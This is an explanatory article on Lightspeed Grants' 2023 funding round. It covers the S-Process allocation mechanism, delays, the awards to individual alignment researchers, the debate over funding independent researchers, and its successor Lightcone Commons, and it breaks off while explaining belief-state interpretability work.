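# Lightspeed Grants' 2023 awards to individual alignment researchers

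## How the 2023 round worked and how individuals got money from it

Lightspeed Grants was a grant programme for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects, especially by reducing the risks of artificial intelligence. It ran for one round, in 2023. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the forum LessWrong, organised the round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied most of the money. In total, Lightcone recommended $9.62 million across 95 awards. About half of the awards are listed under a single person's surname, and many of those people wanted to do research on AI alignment.

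Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find ways of checking that they do. It ranges from mathematics about idealised agents to interpretability, which means working out what computations go on inside a trained neural network. Companies, universities and nonprofits employ many of the people who do it, but the field also has independent researchers, who live on grants and have no employer. Comments under *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a LessWrong post of 19 July 2023, give a rough idea why. One commenter guessed that professors in the field had no room for more students. Another pointed out that an organisation needs money before it can exist, so a newcomer whom grantmakers have never heard of has a better chance with a small request as an independent researcher. (These are impressions from people in the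 field, not survey results.)

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was one existing source of small grants. *April 2023*, a payout report for the fund by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), counted 327 paid grants between January 2022 and April 2023, worth $12.16 million in total, an average of about $37,000. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, co-wrote the report. He had also built the S-Process, a method for dividing money among applicants, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), as he recounts in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

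SFF is a separate programme, and Tallinn was its largest funder too. Habryka described Lightspeed as a kind of spinoff of SFF. The two ran at the same time in the second half of 2023 with different evaluators, and people could apply to both. To avoid funding anyone twice, SFF waited for the Lightspeed amounts and included them in its own calculation (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

### The terms

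*Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* (Habryka, 2023) opened the round on 7 June with a budget of $5 million. Applicants had 30 days to request between $5,000 and $5 million. The post listed four areas of interest: existential catastrophe from AI, new biological pathogens, the reasoning of important decision-makers, and "crucial considerations" that could change how people see the future. Projects in other areas were also welcome. The form was supposed to take one to two hours, and Lightcone held weekly video calls for people who expected to procrastinate or overthink it.

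In a copy of the application Austin Chen submitted for the regranting programme Manifund, the form has fields for a CV, references, a one-sentence description, a project summary and the project's goals. It also has a question about whether the applicant needed an answer before mid-August.

Individuals could apply in their own right, as could nonprofits and projects without charitable status. Under *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, someone asked whether general support for a person counted as a "project". Habryka answered that paying a salary would work, provided the person did enough for the public benefit to justify it to the US tax authorities. He also thought Lightspeed could fund PhDs.

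In the budget question, applicants had to give a rough breakdown of their costs, and individuals who would be living mainly on the grant had to ask for the full payroll cost, including self-employment taxes. In the United States, a self-employed person owes the share of payroll tax that an employer would otherwise pay, so a researcher who needs a $60,000 salary would have to ask for more than $60,000. One commenter objected that nobody could sort out their tax position within the promised two hours. Habryka agreed that it could take longer and advised people to apply anyway.

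Hack Club Bank acted as fiscal sponsor for successful applicants who needed one. A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives a grant on behalf of someone without charitable status and passes it on. Hack Club Bank charged a fee for this. It is unclear how often individuals used this route. SFF's public list of the awards gives only "TBD" as the receiving charity for entries listed by surname.

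### How the S-Process divided the money

About five evaluators read the applications. Lightcone chose them together with the funders, partly for general reasoning ability and partly for having networks that included applicants and their references. They did not vote on each application or give it a score. Each one stated how much an extra dollar would be worth to a project at each level of funding, and software turned those statements into grants. The procedure, as Habryka set it out, goes like this:

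1. Each evaluator uses a graphical tool to draw a curve for each project, giving the value of the next dollar at every funding level. Taken together, the curves put all possible uses of money in order, and a project can appear in that order more than once. An evaluator might rank a researcher's first $40,000 very high and the next $40,000 below several other people's first.
2. Each funder decides how much money each evaluator should distribute.
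3. The software works out what each evaluator would fund with that budget if nobody else were taking part.
4. Wherever several evaluators have given the same dollar to the same project, the software refunds each of them a share, so that together they pay for that dollar once.
5. Each evaluator's refund goes to whatever that evaluator would fund next, ignoring what the others are doing.
6. The software repeats the process until the refunds reach zero or become very small.

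In Habryka's example, four evaluators each give an organisation $1,000. Without refunds the organisation would receive $4,000, which none of the four wanted. Each therefore gets $750 back and pays $250, so the organisation receives 4 × $250 = $1,000. In general, when *n* evaluators fund the same dollar, each pays 1/*n* of it and gets the rest back.

The four now have $3,000 to spend again. Suppose they next choose four different projects. Nothing overlaps on this second pass, so there are no refunds and the process stops. The original $4,000 is then split into $1,000 for the shared favourite and $750 for each of the other four projects. If two of the four had picked the same project instead, each would have recovered half of the overlapping money and there would have been a third pass.

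The same rule applies to unequal amounts. If one evaluator would give a researcher $1,000 and another would give $400, they overlap only on the first $400. Each recovers $200 of that, so the first pays $800, the second pays $200, and the researcher still gets $1,000. On a single pass, then, a project receives the largest sum that any one evaluator wanted to give it, even if others wanted to give less.

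The Survival and Flourishing Fund states that the S-Process generally favours things that at least one evaluator, rather than every evaluator, is excited to fund. An independent researcher therefore needed at least one evaluator's support, but not a majority's. In Habryka's example, backing the organisation without the other three evaluators would have cost an evaluator $1,000 instead of $250, leaving $750 less for everything else on the list. Researchers known to only one evaluator were therefore at a disadvantage, because that evaluator had to consider them worth the whole sum, while several evaluators could share the cost of funding someone whose work they all knew.

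Part of the purpose was to end what Habryka called "donor-chicken", in which each donor holds back to see whether another will pay first and the applicant waits for all of them. Funders could still change how much they gave or withdraw after seeing the evaluations, so no amount was final until they decided.

### Venture grants

An applicant who could not wait up to 60 days could tick a box for a venture grant and briefly explain the urgency. This route skipped the S-Process calculation. A single grantor with a budget read the application and could fund it without waiting for other evaluators or for the round to finish. Lightcone did not yet have its own grantors, so it borrowed them from SFF, whose "speculation grant" programme gives its members budgets for such grants. Lightcone planned to judge the venture grants afterwards and raise or cut each grantor's budget according to how much good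 the grants seemed to have done.

Applicants on this route would get a response within 14 days of submitting the form. Habryka was confident of meeting that deadline, but warned that doing so might mean rejecting a lot of people. If no venture grantor funded a request, it could still go through the main round. Over 200 people, roughly a third of all applicants, chose to be considered for both.

Recipients' experiences varied. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they got a response within a week but still had no cheque two months later. Habryka offered advances to venture grantees who needed money. He explained that the scheme's legal and financial arrangements were running late, and that he expected to be able to send money within a day or two once they were in place. A quick approval helps someone living on grants to plan, but a delay like this is serious because they still need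 the money for rent.

The venture route closed on 29 July. That day, Lightcone emailed everyone who had chosen both routes to say that any grant would now come through the main round, with a decision probably on 14 August and money by the end of the month. Emmanuel Nnadi, who had applied to fund wastewater surveillance in Nigeria, later posted the email. Habryka has since recalled that everyone heard within two weeks whether they would get a venture grant. That is hard to reconcile with an email sent 23 days after applications closed, unless most of its recipients had already had an answer.

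### Too many applications and a late decision

The round drew far more requests than Lightcone could fund. Habryka put the number at about 600 in a comment on *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a LessWrong post of 7 August 2023. The requests totalled around $150 million at the applicants' default amounts and $350 million at their maximum amounts. The default amounts average $250,000 per request, but a few very large requests raise that average, and the typical individual will have asked for much less. The original $5 million could cover about 3% of the default total.

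Habryka thought much of the excess came from good applications. He had found $15–20 million of grants that met the standard he was used to from SFF and the LTFF, and guessed that he would have found another $5–10 million with more time. He expected to distribute between $5 million and $10 million. Other evaluators may have drawn the line elsewhere, but if he was roughly right, the round turned away a good deal of work that would have been funded a year or two earlier.

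Other funders were in a similar position that summer. One commenter on the July post attributed the funding shortage to the November 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose money had drawn many people into the field. News of the shortage spread slowly. The alignment researcher who wrote the August post was on a grant and had started a new project believing that funding for it was likely, but the funding fell through.

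The volume of applications also slowed the decisions. The sixtieth day after the round opened, 6 August, passed without an announcement of the main grants. Habryka told the unpaid venture grantee that the main cause was that the funders still had to decide how much to distribute and through which evaluators. He had allowed a week for this but now expected it to take about three, because Tallinn was busy and hard to reach. He also said that he had made administrative mistakes because of the number of applications, and that the evaluators had to redo some of their figures, which would have delayed the decisions by about four days even without the funders' delay.

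Accounts differ on how late the decisions were. JJ Hepburn, who had run the organisation AI Safety Support and had plenty of experience waiting for grants, later wrote that decisions took much longer than expected but were still fairly quick overall, and that Lightcone had communicated well throughout. Habryka replied under *Uncommon career advice* that the round had kept to its stated dates or overrun them by perhaps a week or two. Part of the difference may come from who was waiting. According to Habryka's account from August, most of the applicants Lightcone turned down heard on time (Nnadi was an exception, because an email to him on 8 August bounced). Those still waiting were mainly people with a good chance of being funded. Habryka offered to tell them their odds, which for some were above 95%.

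More money arrived after Lightcone had sent out rejections, and Habryka reversed a number of them. The awards therefore came in two portions, tranche 1 and tranche 2, and SFF's list shows both amounts for each recipient. "Farnik Interpretability" got all of its $60,000 in tranche 1. "Shai Interpretability Research" got $57,500 in tranche 1 and another $18,000 in tranche 2. "Carey AI Safety Research" got nothing in tranche 1 and $191,000 in tranche 2, as one would expect from a reversed rejection, although SFF doesn't mark which recipients were first rejected.

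## What the public list shows about sizes and kinds of work

The only public list of the awards is part of a table that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) published for its own round in the second half of that year. The first column is headed "Organization", though many of the entries are people, and the next column gives the Lightspeed amounts. Each entry shows the total and, in brackets, the part of it from tranche 1, so adding the two figures would count most of the money twice. Shai's award, for example, appears as $75,500 ($57,500).

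According to a warning on the page, it contains "most" of the recommendations and more may appear later. The Lightspeed list seems complete, though, because its 95 awards add up to $9,623,415, which matches SFF's total of $9.62 million.

### What the list leaves out

The table lists recommended amounts and doesn't confirm payment. For four organisations, a speculation grant from SFF had already covered the tranche 2 award, so the $9.62 million includes about $451,000 that they were not meant to receive on top of those grants. None of the surname awards has such an adjustment.

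The list also doesn't give each award's intended length, the amount the applicant asked for, or how much of the money was for living costs. Farnik's $60,000 could be a year's salary, or six months' salary plus a budget for computing. Readers therefore can't work out what Lightspeed thought a researcher should be paid per year.

For 68 of the 95 awards, including all 50 surname awards, the columns for the receiving charity and the purpose contain only "TBD via Lightspeed Grant announcement". That announcement doesn't seem to have appeared. Lightcone later acknowledged that it should have published its own table, but said this became a lower priority once SFF included the awards in its table. Lightcone also said it might release a retrospective, but there is no sign of one.

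The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps a longer list of recommendations from all its rounds, which now runs to 2026. None of the 68 awards is on it, so anyone who relied on it would conclude that Lightspeed had funded no individuals. The list also leaves out tranche 1 for the organisations it does include. For example, it shows $23,000 for the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, whose full Lightspeed award was $339,900.

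The LTFF disclosed more about its grants than Lightspeed did. Bergal and colleagues withheld public reports for only 52 grantees, about a sixth of the total, at the grantees' request. For each individual Lightspeed funded, the public has only a surname and two or three words about the work.

### Sizes of the surname awards

The 50 awards listed under a surname went to 48 people, because Elizabeth Van Nostrand received three. These awards total $3.87 million, or 40% of the money. Their median is $51,300, and the middle half are between about $19,000 and $89,000. The other 45 awards went mostly to organisations and have a median of $82,700, about 1.6 times as much.

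Ten of the 50 awards were for $100,000 or more, and these totalled $2.29 million, or 59% of the surname total. The largest, $404,200 for "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation", was the third-largest award in the round, after those to the research organisations Orthogonal ($493,000) and FAR AI ($472,577). Thirteen people received less than $20,000 each, which came to about $117,000, or 3% of the surname total.

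Some awards were smaller than the $5,000 minimum request. "Chaudhry AI-Bio Policy" and "Hiremath Interpretability Tools" each got $1,000, and "Filan AI Risk Podcast" got $2,200. Unless Lightcone waived its minimum, these applicants received less than half of what they had asked for, which the S-Process allows. Individuals' tranche 2 money came in whole thousands, and nine awards listed by surname got exactly $1,000 from it. For seven of them this was a small addition to an earlier award, but for Chaudhry and Hiremath it was the whole award. If the minimum applied, it's not clear what those two projects could do with a fifth or less of their budgets.

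Tranche 2 fully funded ten surname awards, worth $651,000 in total, including Carey's $191,000 and the $111,000 for "Raffel Alignment Methods Review". Another 34 combined money from both tranches, and only six came wholly from tranche 1. Individuals received about 40% of the money in each tranche, so tranche 2 didn't change the split between individuals and organisations.

Lightspeed made fewer, larger grants than the LTFF. The average award listed under a surname was about $77,000, roughly double the LTFF's average of $37,000 across all its grants. This comparison is rough because a few large awards push Lightspeed's average well above its median, and the two programmes may have funded people for different lengths of time. Lightspeed also funded a smaller share of requests. It made 95 awards from roughly 600 requests, or about 16%, while the LTFF accepted 37.4% of its applications, or half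 if one leaves out those it rejected without a full review.

### How much went to individuals

The 40% figure depends on counting an award as support for an individual if its label starts with what looks like one person's name, unless a lab's name follows. This includes several awards that clearly paid for more than one person's work.

Four of these stand out:

- "Campos Safer AI Project" ($325,800) appears to be the organisation SaferAI, for which SFF had already recommended $214,000 in 2022.
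- "Schnabel AI Safety Litigation" ($404,200) was for legal action.
- "Gleave Alignment Summit" ($187,500) was for an event.
- "Bos Catalyze Impact" ($30,000) names an organisation that later received an SFF recommendation under its own name.

Without these four awards, the individuals' share falls to $2.92 million, or 30%. The median barely changes, at $50,600, because three of the four were among the largest awards and the fourth was below the median.

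A reader who is interested mainly in alignment researchers would want a narrower count. For 23 of the surname awards, the label names technical safety research or, in one case, training for it. These total $1.95 million, or 20% of the round, with a median of $60,000. Twenty of the labels are reasonably plain, such as "Thibodeau Alignment Research" and "Howe RL Safety Research" (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it). The other three are judgement calls:

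- "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study" ($52,000) is probably about models that predict sequences of actions.
- "Dupuis Cyborg Cognition" ($87,000) probably refers to people doing research in close combination with language models, which alignment researchers were calling "cyborgism" at the time.
- "Hu Alignment Upskilling" ($10,600) is for learning to do the research.

Leaving these out gives $1.80 million, or 19%. Three more awards could arguably be included: "Haddad Automating Experts" ($186,700), "Monson Energy Surface Extraction" ($62,800) and "Jones Cybersecurity for AI" ($32,500). Adding them to the 23 gives $2.23 million, or 23%. The biggest doubt among the "plain" labels is "Hebbar Cognition Theory" ($269,200), which doesn't mention AI. Even so, about a fifth seems right for technical research by named individuals.

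The surname rule can also miss individuals. "Shard Theory Model Internals" ($116,500), "Freestyle Research" ($96,000) and "LLM Safety Research" ($44,000) might each have gone to one person or a small team. "Acs Base Rate Forecast" ($27,000) could refer to someone called Acs or to the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS), which has its own entry. If all four went to individuals, the broadest share would rise from 40% to 43%. Lightspeed also gave $197,659 to the LTFF, which makes grants to individuals, so some of that money may have reached researchers indirectly.

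Two of the names are also uncertain. "Short Women in AI Safety" ($52,400) probably refers to Claire Short, since Manifund's *Mikolaj Kniejski*, a page about another applicant, lists her "Program for Women in AI Alignment Research". "Miles AI Safety Info" ($97,000) seems to concern the same website as a separate entry, "Stampy's AI Safety Info" ($99,000), so it may have supported a team.

### Kinds of work

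The table below groups all 50 surname awards by the wording of their labels. One exception is "Payor Alignment Research", which is under theory because SFF's 2026 recommendations include money for "Formal Verification Foundations Research" led by James Payor. The first four rows contain the 23 technical awards.

| Kind of work | Awards | Total | Recipients and amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 7 | $412,600 | Nabeshima $88,900; Levoso $86,000; Shai $75,500; Farnik $60,000; Carroll $50,900; Jose $50,300; Hiremath $1,000 |
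| Theory and agent foundations | 4 | $668,100 | Hebbar $269,200; Payor $266,000; Jha $100,400; Fox $32,500 |
| Other technical safety research | 11 | $860,100 | Wang $244,500; Carey $191,000; Raffel $111,000; Thibodeau $88,000; Dupuis $87,000; Bloom $52,000; Bhatt $40,000; Khan $20,000; Pope $10,800; Krachun $9,900; Howe $5,900 |
| Upskilling | 1 | $10,600 | Hu $10,600 |
| Organisations, litigation and an event | 4 | $947,500 | Schnabel $404,200; Campos $325,800; Gleave $187,500; Bos $30,000 |
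| Policy and advocacy | 5 | $215,200 | Elmore $88,900; Vipra $54,900; Schons $40,400; Colbourn $30,000; Chaudhry $1,000 |
| Outreach, teaching and community | 8 | $253,900 | Miles $97,000; Short $52,400; Agrawal $51,700; Ward $24,600; Hayman $13,700; Vymenets $7,300; Csendes $5,000; Filan $2,200 |
| Outside AI | 5 | $148,600 | Van Nostrand $60,000, $22,500 and $19,300; Bilski $30,000; Wiebe $16,800 |
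| Unclear, or support for someone else | 5 | $354,500 | Haddad $186,700; Monson $62,800; Newberry $59,200; Jones $32,500; Marks $13,300 |

Interpretability is the most common specific topic. Apart from Hiremath's $1,000, the awards for it range from Jose's $50,300 to Nabeshima's $88,900. Sums in that range could plausibly support one person for several months to about a year. Carroll's award is labeled "developmental" interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training.

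Agent foundations, the subject of Jha's award, is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. Theory received more money than interpretability, though it had fewer researchers. Hebbar and Payor received over $500,000 between them, more than all seven interpretability researchers combined. Awards of that size could cover several years or more than one salary. The list doesn't include that information, so the amounts don't show that the evaluators thought theory was more valuable per year of work.

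Many of the other technical awards have vague labels. The awards to Wang, Carey, Bhatt and Krachun, which range from $9,900 to $244,500, are all labeled just "AI Safety Research". Khan's label, "AI Debate Oversight", is more specific. It refers to having AI systems argue against each other so that a less capable judge can decide which is right.

Only Hu's label mentions upskilling. "Csendes Cavendish Scholarship" may have been something similar, perhaps at Cavendish Labs, which has its own $88,000 award. Total spending on upskilling was probably higher than the $10,600 in the table, since a beginner's award could easily be labelled "AI Safety Research". Still, the round gave far more to training programmes than to people the list identifies as learners. MATS London, part of a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, got $282,300. "Hayman MLAB Oxford" ($13,700) also seems to have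 funded teaching, since MLAB is a machine-learning bootcamp for people who want to work on alignment.

The advocacy awards went to people who wanted to stop or delay the development of more powerful AI. "Elmore AI Moratorium Movement" got $88,900 and "Colbourn AGI Moratorium" got $30,000. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.) Entries whose labels mention a pause or moratorium, including $20,000 for the campaign group PauseAI, total $138,900, or 1.4% of the round. The full amount for this cause may be higher, since other entries may have supported it under vaguer names.

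The policy grants include $54,900 for "Vipra AI Trade Safety Assessment" and $40,400 for "Schons AI Pharma Regulation". The second title could refer either to applying the lessons of drug regulation to AI or to regulating AI in the drug industry.

Some awards had no obvious connection to AI, which fits the original invitation to apply with projects in other areas. Van Nostrand received three awards, totaling $101,800, for work on vegan nutrition, stimulants and "paradigms". Wiebe received $16,800 for work on the replication crisis, the discovery that many published scientific findings don't hold up when other researchers repeat the studies. Bilski received $30,000 for a study of war strategy. These five awards make up about 4% of the money listed under surnames.

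"Newberry Bostrom Assistant Hire" ($59,200) was apparently for hiring an assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, so the person named on the award may have been supporting someone else's research. It is unclear from the title what kind of work "Marks Runway Crowdfunding" ($13,300) funded.

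## Why Lightcone backed individuals, and the case against

Lightcone has not published a retrospective, so its reasons for particular awards remain unknown. In the 2023 call for applications, Habryka wrote only that Lightcone, the evaluators or the funders might make evaluations public. His general remarks about small projects and slow funders help explain why the programme was open to individuals, but not why it chose these ones.

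Habryka's previous fund, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), had explained more about its grants. Its *April 2019* (2019) gave some of the reasoning behind $875,150 of grants to 21 recipients, and Habryka posted the same details on the Effective Altruism Forum and answered questions there. By the *December 2021* report, the managers had more grants to write up and too little time, so they planned one-sentence summaries for most of them. They still highlighted some, including $50,000 for John Wentworth's independent alignment research. In the Lightspeed call, Habryka mentioned the decline in these write-ups as a drawback for the LTFF's donors. Lightspeed's funders could read the applications and evaluations.

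### The stated reasons

Habryka's main complaint about existing grantmakers was that applicants could wait months for an answer, often without any updates. He argued that this makes small experiments much harder to run, because people have to wait once before trying an idea and again before continuing with one that worked. If each decision takes three months, someone who wants to do a two-month trial followed by a six-month project spends six months waiting for eight months of work. An organisation with two years of money can keep working while it applies for more. Habryka was talking about small projects rather than individuals, but individuals often have the smallest projects and the least money to fall back on.

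The call also listed seven past grants by the LTFF and SFF that Habryka considered particularly good. Two went to individuals. Robert Miles got $82,000, including a year's salary, to make videos and podcasts about AI safety and build a community for newcomers. Daniel Filan got $23,544 for 12 more episodes of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. (Lightspeed later recommended $2,200 for "Filan AI Risk Podcast", enough for about one episode at that price.) Together, the two grants made up about 9% of the $1.23 million on the list, and neither paid for research. They show that Habryka was willing to pay one person's salary, but they are weak evidence that he preferred independent researchers.

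In *Lightcone Commons*, the July 2026 announcement of a new funding platform, Habryka wrote that many of the most effective grants are small. He gave no figures, and a small grant can also go to a group. One of the seven model grants was $13,000 for RADVAC, a collective of scientists developing COVID vaccines that people could give themselves. If he's right, a funder who only makes large grants will miss some of the best opportunities. In 2023 he thought funders had poor ways of finding them. They could look among their friends, start a foundation, or give their money to a fund like the LTFF and lose control over it. Evaluators with wide networks would let funders support people they had never met.

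Others have made a fuller case for funding individuals than Lightcone has. In a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, supporters of "person-first" philanthropy argued that it puts more of the money into the person's ideas and less into offices and administration. They also thought that many people with different views would make less correlated mistakes than a few large organisations. Under this approach, the funder trusts the recipient to decide which problem matters. Lightspeed adopted it only partly, since applicants had to describe a project and its goals.

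### Whether people do better research alone

One participant in that discussion mentioned a common belief in the field that most people do worse alignment research on their own than in a university, nonprofit or company. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, similarly argues in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that independent research suits few people and lacks mentoring and stability.

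Another commenter disagreed, saying that most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small organisations. The commenter thought that working at AI laboratories had led many alignment researchers into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, and that many academics had done the same or started chasing prestige.

Part of this reply is an argument for small teams, because the commenter's examples were Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, described as having three or four people each. The commenter also conceded that many independent researchers never gain traction and that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire. Neither side offered data, but both could be right if most independent researchers do worse than they would in a job and a few do extremely well. A funder who mainly wants those few successes might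 accept that, and the S-Process suits such a funder because one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough. It's a worse bet for the researcher, who is more likely to be in the majority.

Someone else suggested asking whether the person is replaceable. A charity can replace an employee who leaves and continue the project, but a project funded by a grant to one person usually ends when that person loses interest. That seems a good reason to fund training programmes as organisations. It applies less to an unusual research idea that only one person understands well enough to pursue.

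The stability problem got worse in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) put roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its funding bar on hold because it was unsure how much money it would have. An applicant from the end of April commented on the post *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* that they had received neither a rejection nor a notice about the hold. Lightspeed offered no long-term security either, since it never ran again and grantees could not renew.

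A different worry is that funders and researchers in AI safety listen mostly to each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a parallel system in which young researchers can train, find funding and publish without leaving the field's "ideological island". Lightspeed was open to this criticism because Lightcone chose evaluators partly for their connections to applicants. The person-first reply is that backing many different people produces a wider range of ideas. That works only if the evaluators know different people. If all five move in the same circles, an outsider may have no supporter.

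A fund's grants partly reflect who applies, so even insiders can be missing from them. In *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a commenter asked the LTFF why its choices differed so much from the AI safety writers the commenter rated highly on LessWrong, such as Wentworth and Steve Byrnes. One of the people named replied that they basically hadn't applied yet, though the fund had technically declined them once.

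### Grants as a person's income

The grantee who was still waiting for a cheque after two months also suspected that using a process made for organisations to fund individuals was "kind of doomed". They saw two better options. A funder could pay for specific projects without expecting the grant to be someone's whole income, as long as it paid enough to make up for the risk and inconvenience of freelancing. Or it could act more like an employer, with regular feedback and rolling payments.

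Some Lightspeed awards may have fitted the first option. The $5,900 for "Howe RL Safety Research" was too small to have been meant as a year's income in most places. Awards of $50,000 to $90,000 are harder to interpret, and some of those recipients were probably living on the money.

Habryka agreed that a more formal system of advances would be useful, and said that venture grants were in some sense an attempt at one. Advances would help people whose first payment is late, but they answer only part of the objection, because they wouldn't give a researcher feedback during the project or an income after it.

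JJ Hepburn thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a programme meant to be fast, because as far as he knew nobody had ever run it quickly. Habryka pointed to the venture grants, which he considered by far the quickest way to get a decision. This defends the venture route well, but most applicants hadn't chosen it.

### The cost of judging small awards

Lightcone paid each of the five evaluators $20,000. Habryka estimated that the round also took about eight months of staff time, much of it his own. He valued his time at about $700,000 a year to the organisation, although his actual salary was zero. At that rate, all eight months would be worth about $467,000. Adding the evaluators' $100,000 gives $567,000, or about 6% of the money recommended. This probably overstates the value of the staff time, but it leaves out what Habryka called large, diffuse effects on the organisation's attention.

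A small request can take as long to judge as a large one. The evaluators' pay alone came to about $1,050 per award, slightly more than Chaudhry or Hiremath received. Each evaluator got about $33 per application. EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, was offering its grantmakers about $60 an hour at the time, and at that rate $33 would pay for about 33 minutes.

SFF's evaluators have had even less time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that SFF's 2026 round had over 200 applications, even after a first filter, and that evaluators were supposed to spend 30 hours on it. That is about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz spent more than 30 hours, as in earlier rounds, and still felt short of time.

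The evaluators' workload is hard to reduce. As the grantee whose cheque came late pointed out, a cap on applications would exclude some good ones, and spending less time on each would favour applicants who are familiar or easy to understand. Good additional evaluators are hard to find and usually have other valuable work.

Whether half an hour is enough depends on how hard it is to judge people, and participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed about this. One thought it was quite easy to get a good idea of someone's promise in under an hour. Another thought picking exceptional individuals was much harder than picking a decent organisation. A third had given money, typically a few thousand dollars, to friends who were short of it while doing important work, and reported that a strong majority of them later won big grants or contracts from respected organisations. This result is encouraging,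 but it is the donor's own account and concerns people the donor already knew well. An evaluator might do similarly well with acquaintances but would find a stranger's application much harder to judge.

### Why there was no second round

Habryka later said that Lightcone couldn't sustainably run more rounds without about $500,000 a year for the work itself. That is roughly 5% of what the 2023 round gave away. Open Philanthropy, then a major funder of AI safety, had told Lightcone that it would pay only for its work on LessWrong, and soon stopped paying for that too. Habryka added that coordinating other people's funding doesn't pay well, and that distributing millions of dollars "didn't combine very well with being sued by FTX".

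So Lightspeed ended at least partly because of its running costs. Habryka didn't mention the results of grants to individuals as a reason, and he was interested in restarting the program.

### What Lightcone Commons keeps and changes

Lightcone Commons can pay for itself through a 5% fee that funders pay on top of their grants, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to Lightcone. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million. Large funders get a discount, but at the full rates a $20 million round would bring Lightcone $600,000, more than he had wanted for a whole year of Lightspeed. The grant money also comes from more people. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also funded Open Philanthropy, planned to give about $5 million.

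Individuals can still apply. Lightcone provides fiscal sponsorship for those whose work qualifies as charitable, and some funders can support those whose work doesn't. The form has four required sections, and applicants can edit their answers after submitting. Evaluators can recommend people who never applied, which could help with the problem raised in the LTFF thread. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, one of the first evaluators, is a former Lightspeed recipient.

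Some people will still have trouble getting paid. Habryka warned that sending money to Russia or India is close to impossible. A commenter in India suggested paying for research under a contract instead of making a grant, and Habryka said he would look into it.

Evaluators who want to fund the same project now split the cost in proportion to their budgets instead of equally. If evaluators with budgets of $3 million and $1 million both want to give a researcher $40,000, they pay $30,000 and $10,000. Under the old rule, each would have paid $20,000. A researcher backed by only one evaluator is no better off, because that evaluator still pays the full amount.

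Commons keeps a fast route like Lightspeed's venture grants, in which "direct grantors" can fund projects before a round. Suppose one of them gives a researcher $10,000 and the next round allocates $40,000 to the same project. Of that $40,000, $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the researcher gets the other $30,000. The researcher can start sooner, but the grantor risks not being repaid if the round allocates nothing.

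Habryka planned only limited direct grants in the first round, but in future wants most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks. Funders must pay the main awards within two months of committing to them or lose access to later rounds. Regular rounds, initially every three months, should also make renewals easier to apply for. The Lightspeed grantee wanted an employer-like arrangement, which these measures do not provide.

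Evaluators no longer have to look at every application. Mowshowitz welcomes this and plans to skip most applications outside his main interests. In SFF's process, at least one evaluator has usually investigated each application. The change should give evaluators more time for each application they read, but it could hurt a little-known researcher in an area that no evaluator covers. In Commons, that researcher can count only on Lightcone's screening team, which rates every application from one to five stars. A commenter asked how much these ratings would influence where the money goes.

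The evaluators' fee might also discourage them from recommending individuals. An evaluator earns $10,000 for recommending $500,000 of grants, whether the money goes to one organisation or to ten researchers, but ten researchers usually take longer to check. Evaluators who care about their reputation may do the extra work anyway, since funders choose which evaluators to follow partly by the quality of their recommendations.

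Lightcone has decided the first round's grants and published a report on them, linked from Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*. Funders can publish the grants they make, and evaluators can publish their rankings with each project's name and the amount it received, under the rules in Lightcone Commons' *Apply*.

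## What the recipients produced

A surname and an amount aren't enough to identify a recipient with confidence. The best evidence is the recipient's own statement in a CV, a progress report or a paper's acknowledgements. At least two of the 23 technical safety awards have such evidence, because Adam Shai and Joseph Bloom both credited Lightspeed with funding particular work. Lucy Farnik also credits Lightspeed, though perhaps for a different award from the one listed under Farnik. The awards listed under these three surnames total $187,500, just under 10% of the money for technical research by named individuals.

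These cases can't be used to estimate a success rate. People thank a funder when they have something to publish, so acknowledgements overrepresent the projects that worked. Researchers with common surnames, such as Wang or Khan, may also have published a lot that is hard to match to the list. The other 20 awards may have led to excellent work or to none.

### Shai and the shape of a prediction

Shai had spent more than a decade in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford, before moving into AI safety. The Lightspeed grant paid for the first part of the work on *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, which Shai posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 16 April 2024. Shai finished the work as an affiliate of PIBBSS, an organisation that brings ideas from other sciences into AI safety.

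Shai and four collaborators asked what a language model must keep track of to predict text well. Training rewards the model only for predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The group took its answer from computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

Their simplest example is a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, one for each position in the cycle. Someone who knows the cycle but starts watching at an arbitrary moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose they then see a 1. The fixed "1" position always produces a 1 and the random position does so half the time, so the fixed position is twice as likely to have produced it. The random digit therefore comes next with probability 2/3, and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is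 also a 1, only the random position can have produced it, so they know that a 0 follows.

Such a set of probabilities is called a "belief state", though the term doesn't imply that a network believes anything in the ordinary sense. Bayes' rule gives the update after each token. Suppose *b* is the row of current probabilities, and *T* is a table giving, for each current and next hidden state, the chance of making that move and emitting the token that just appeared. The new probabilities are then *bT* divided by the sum of its entries.

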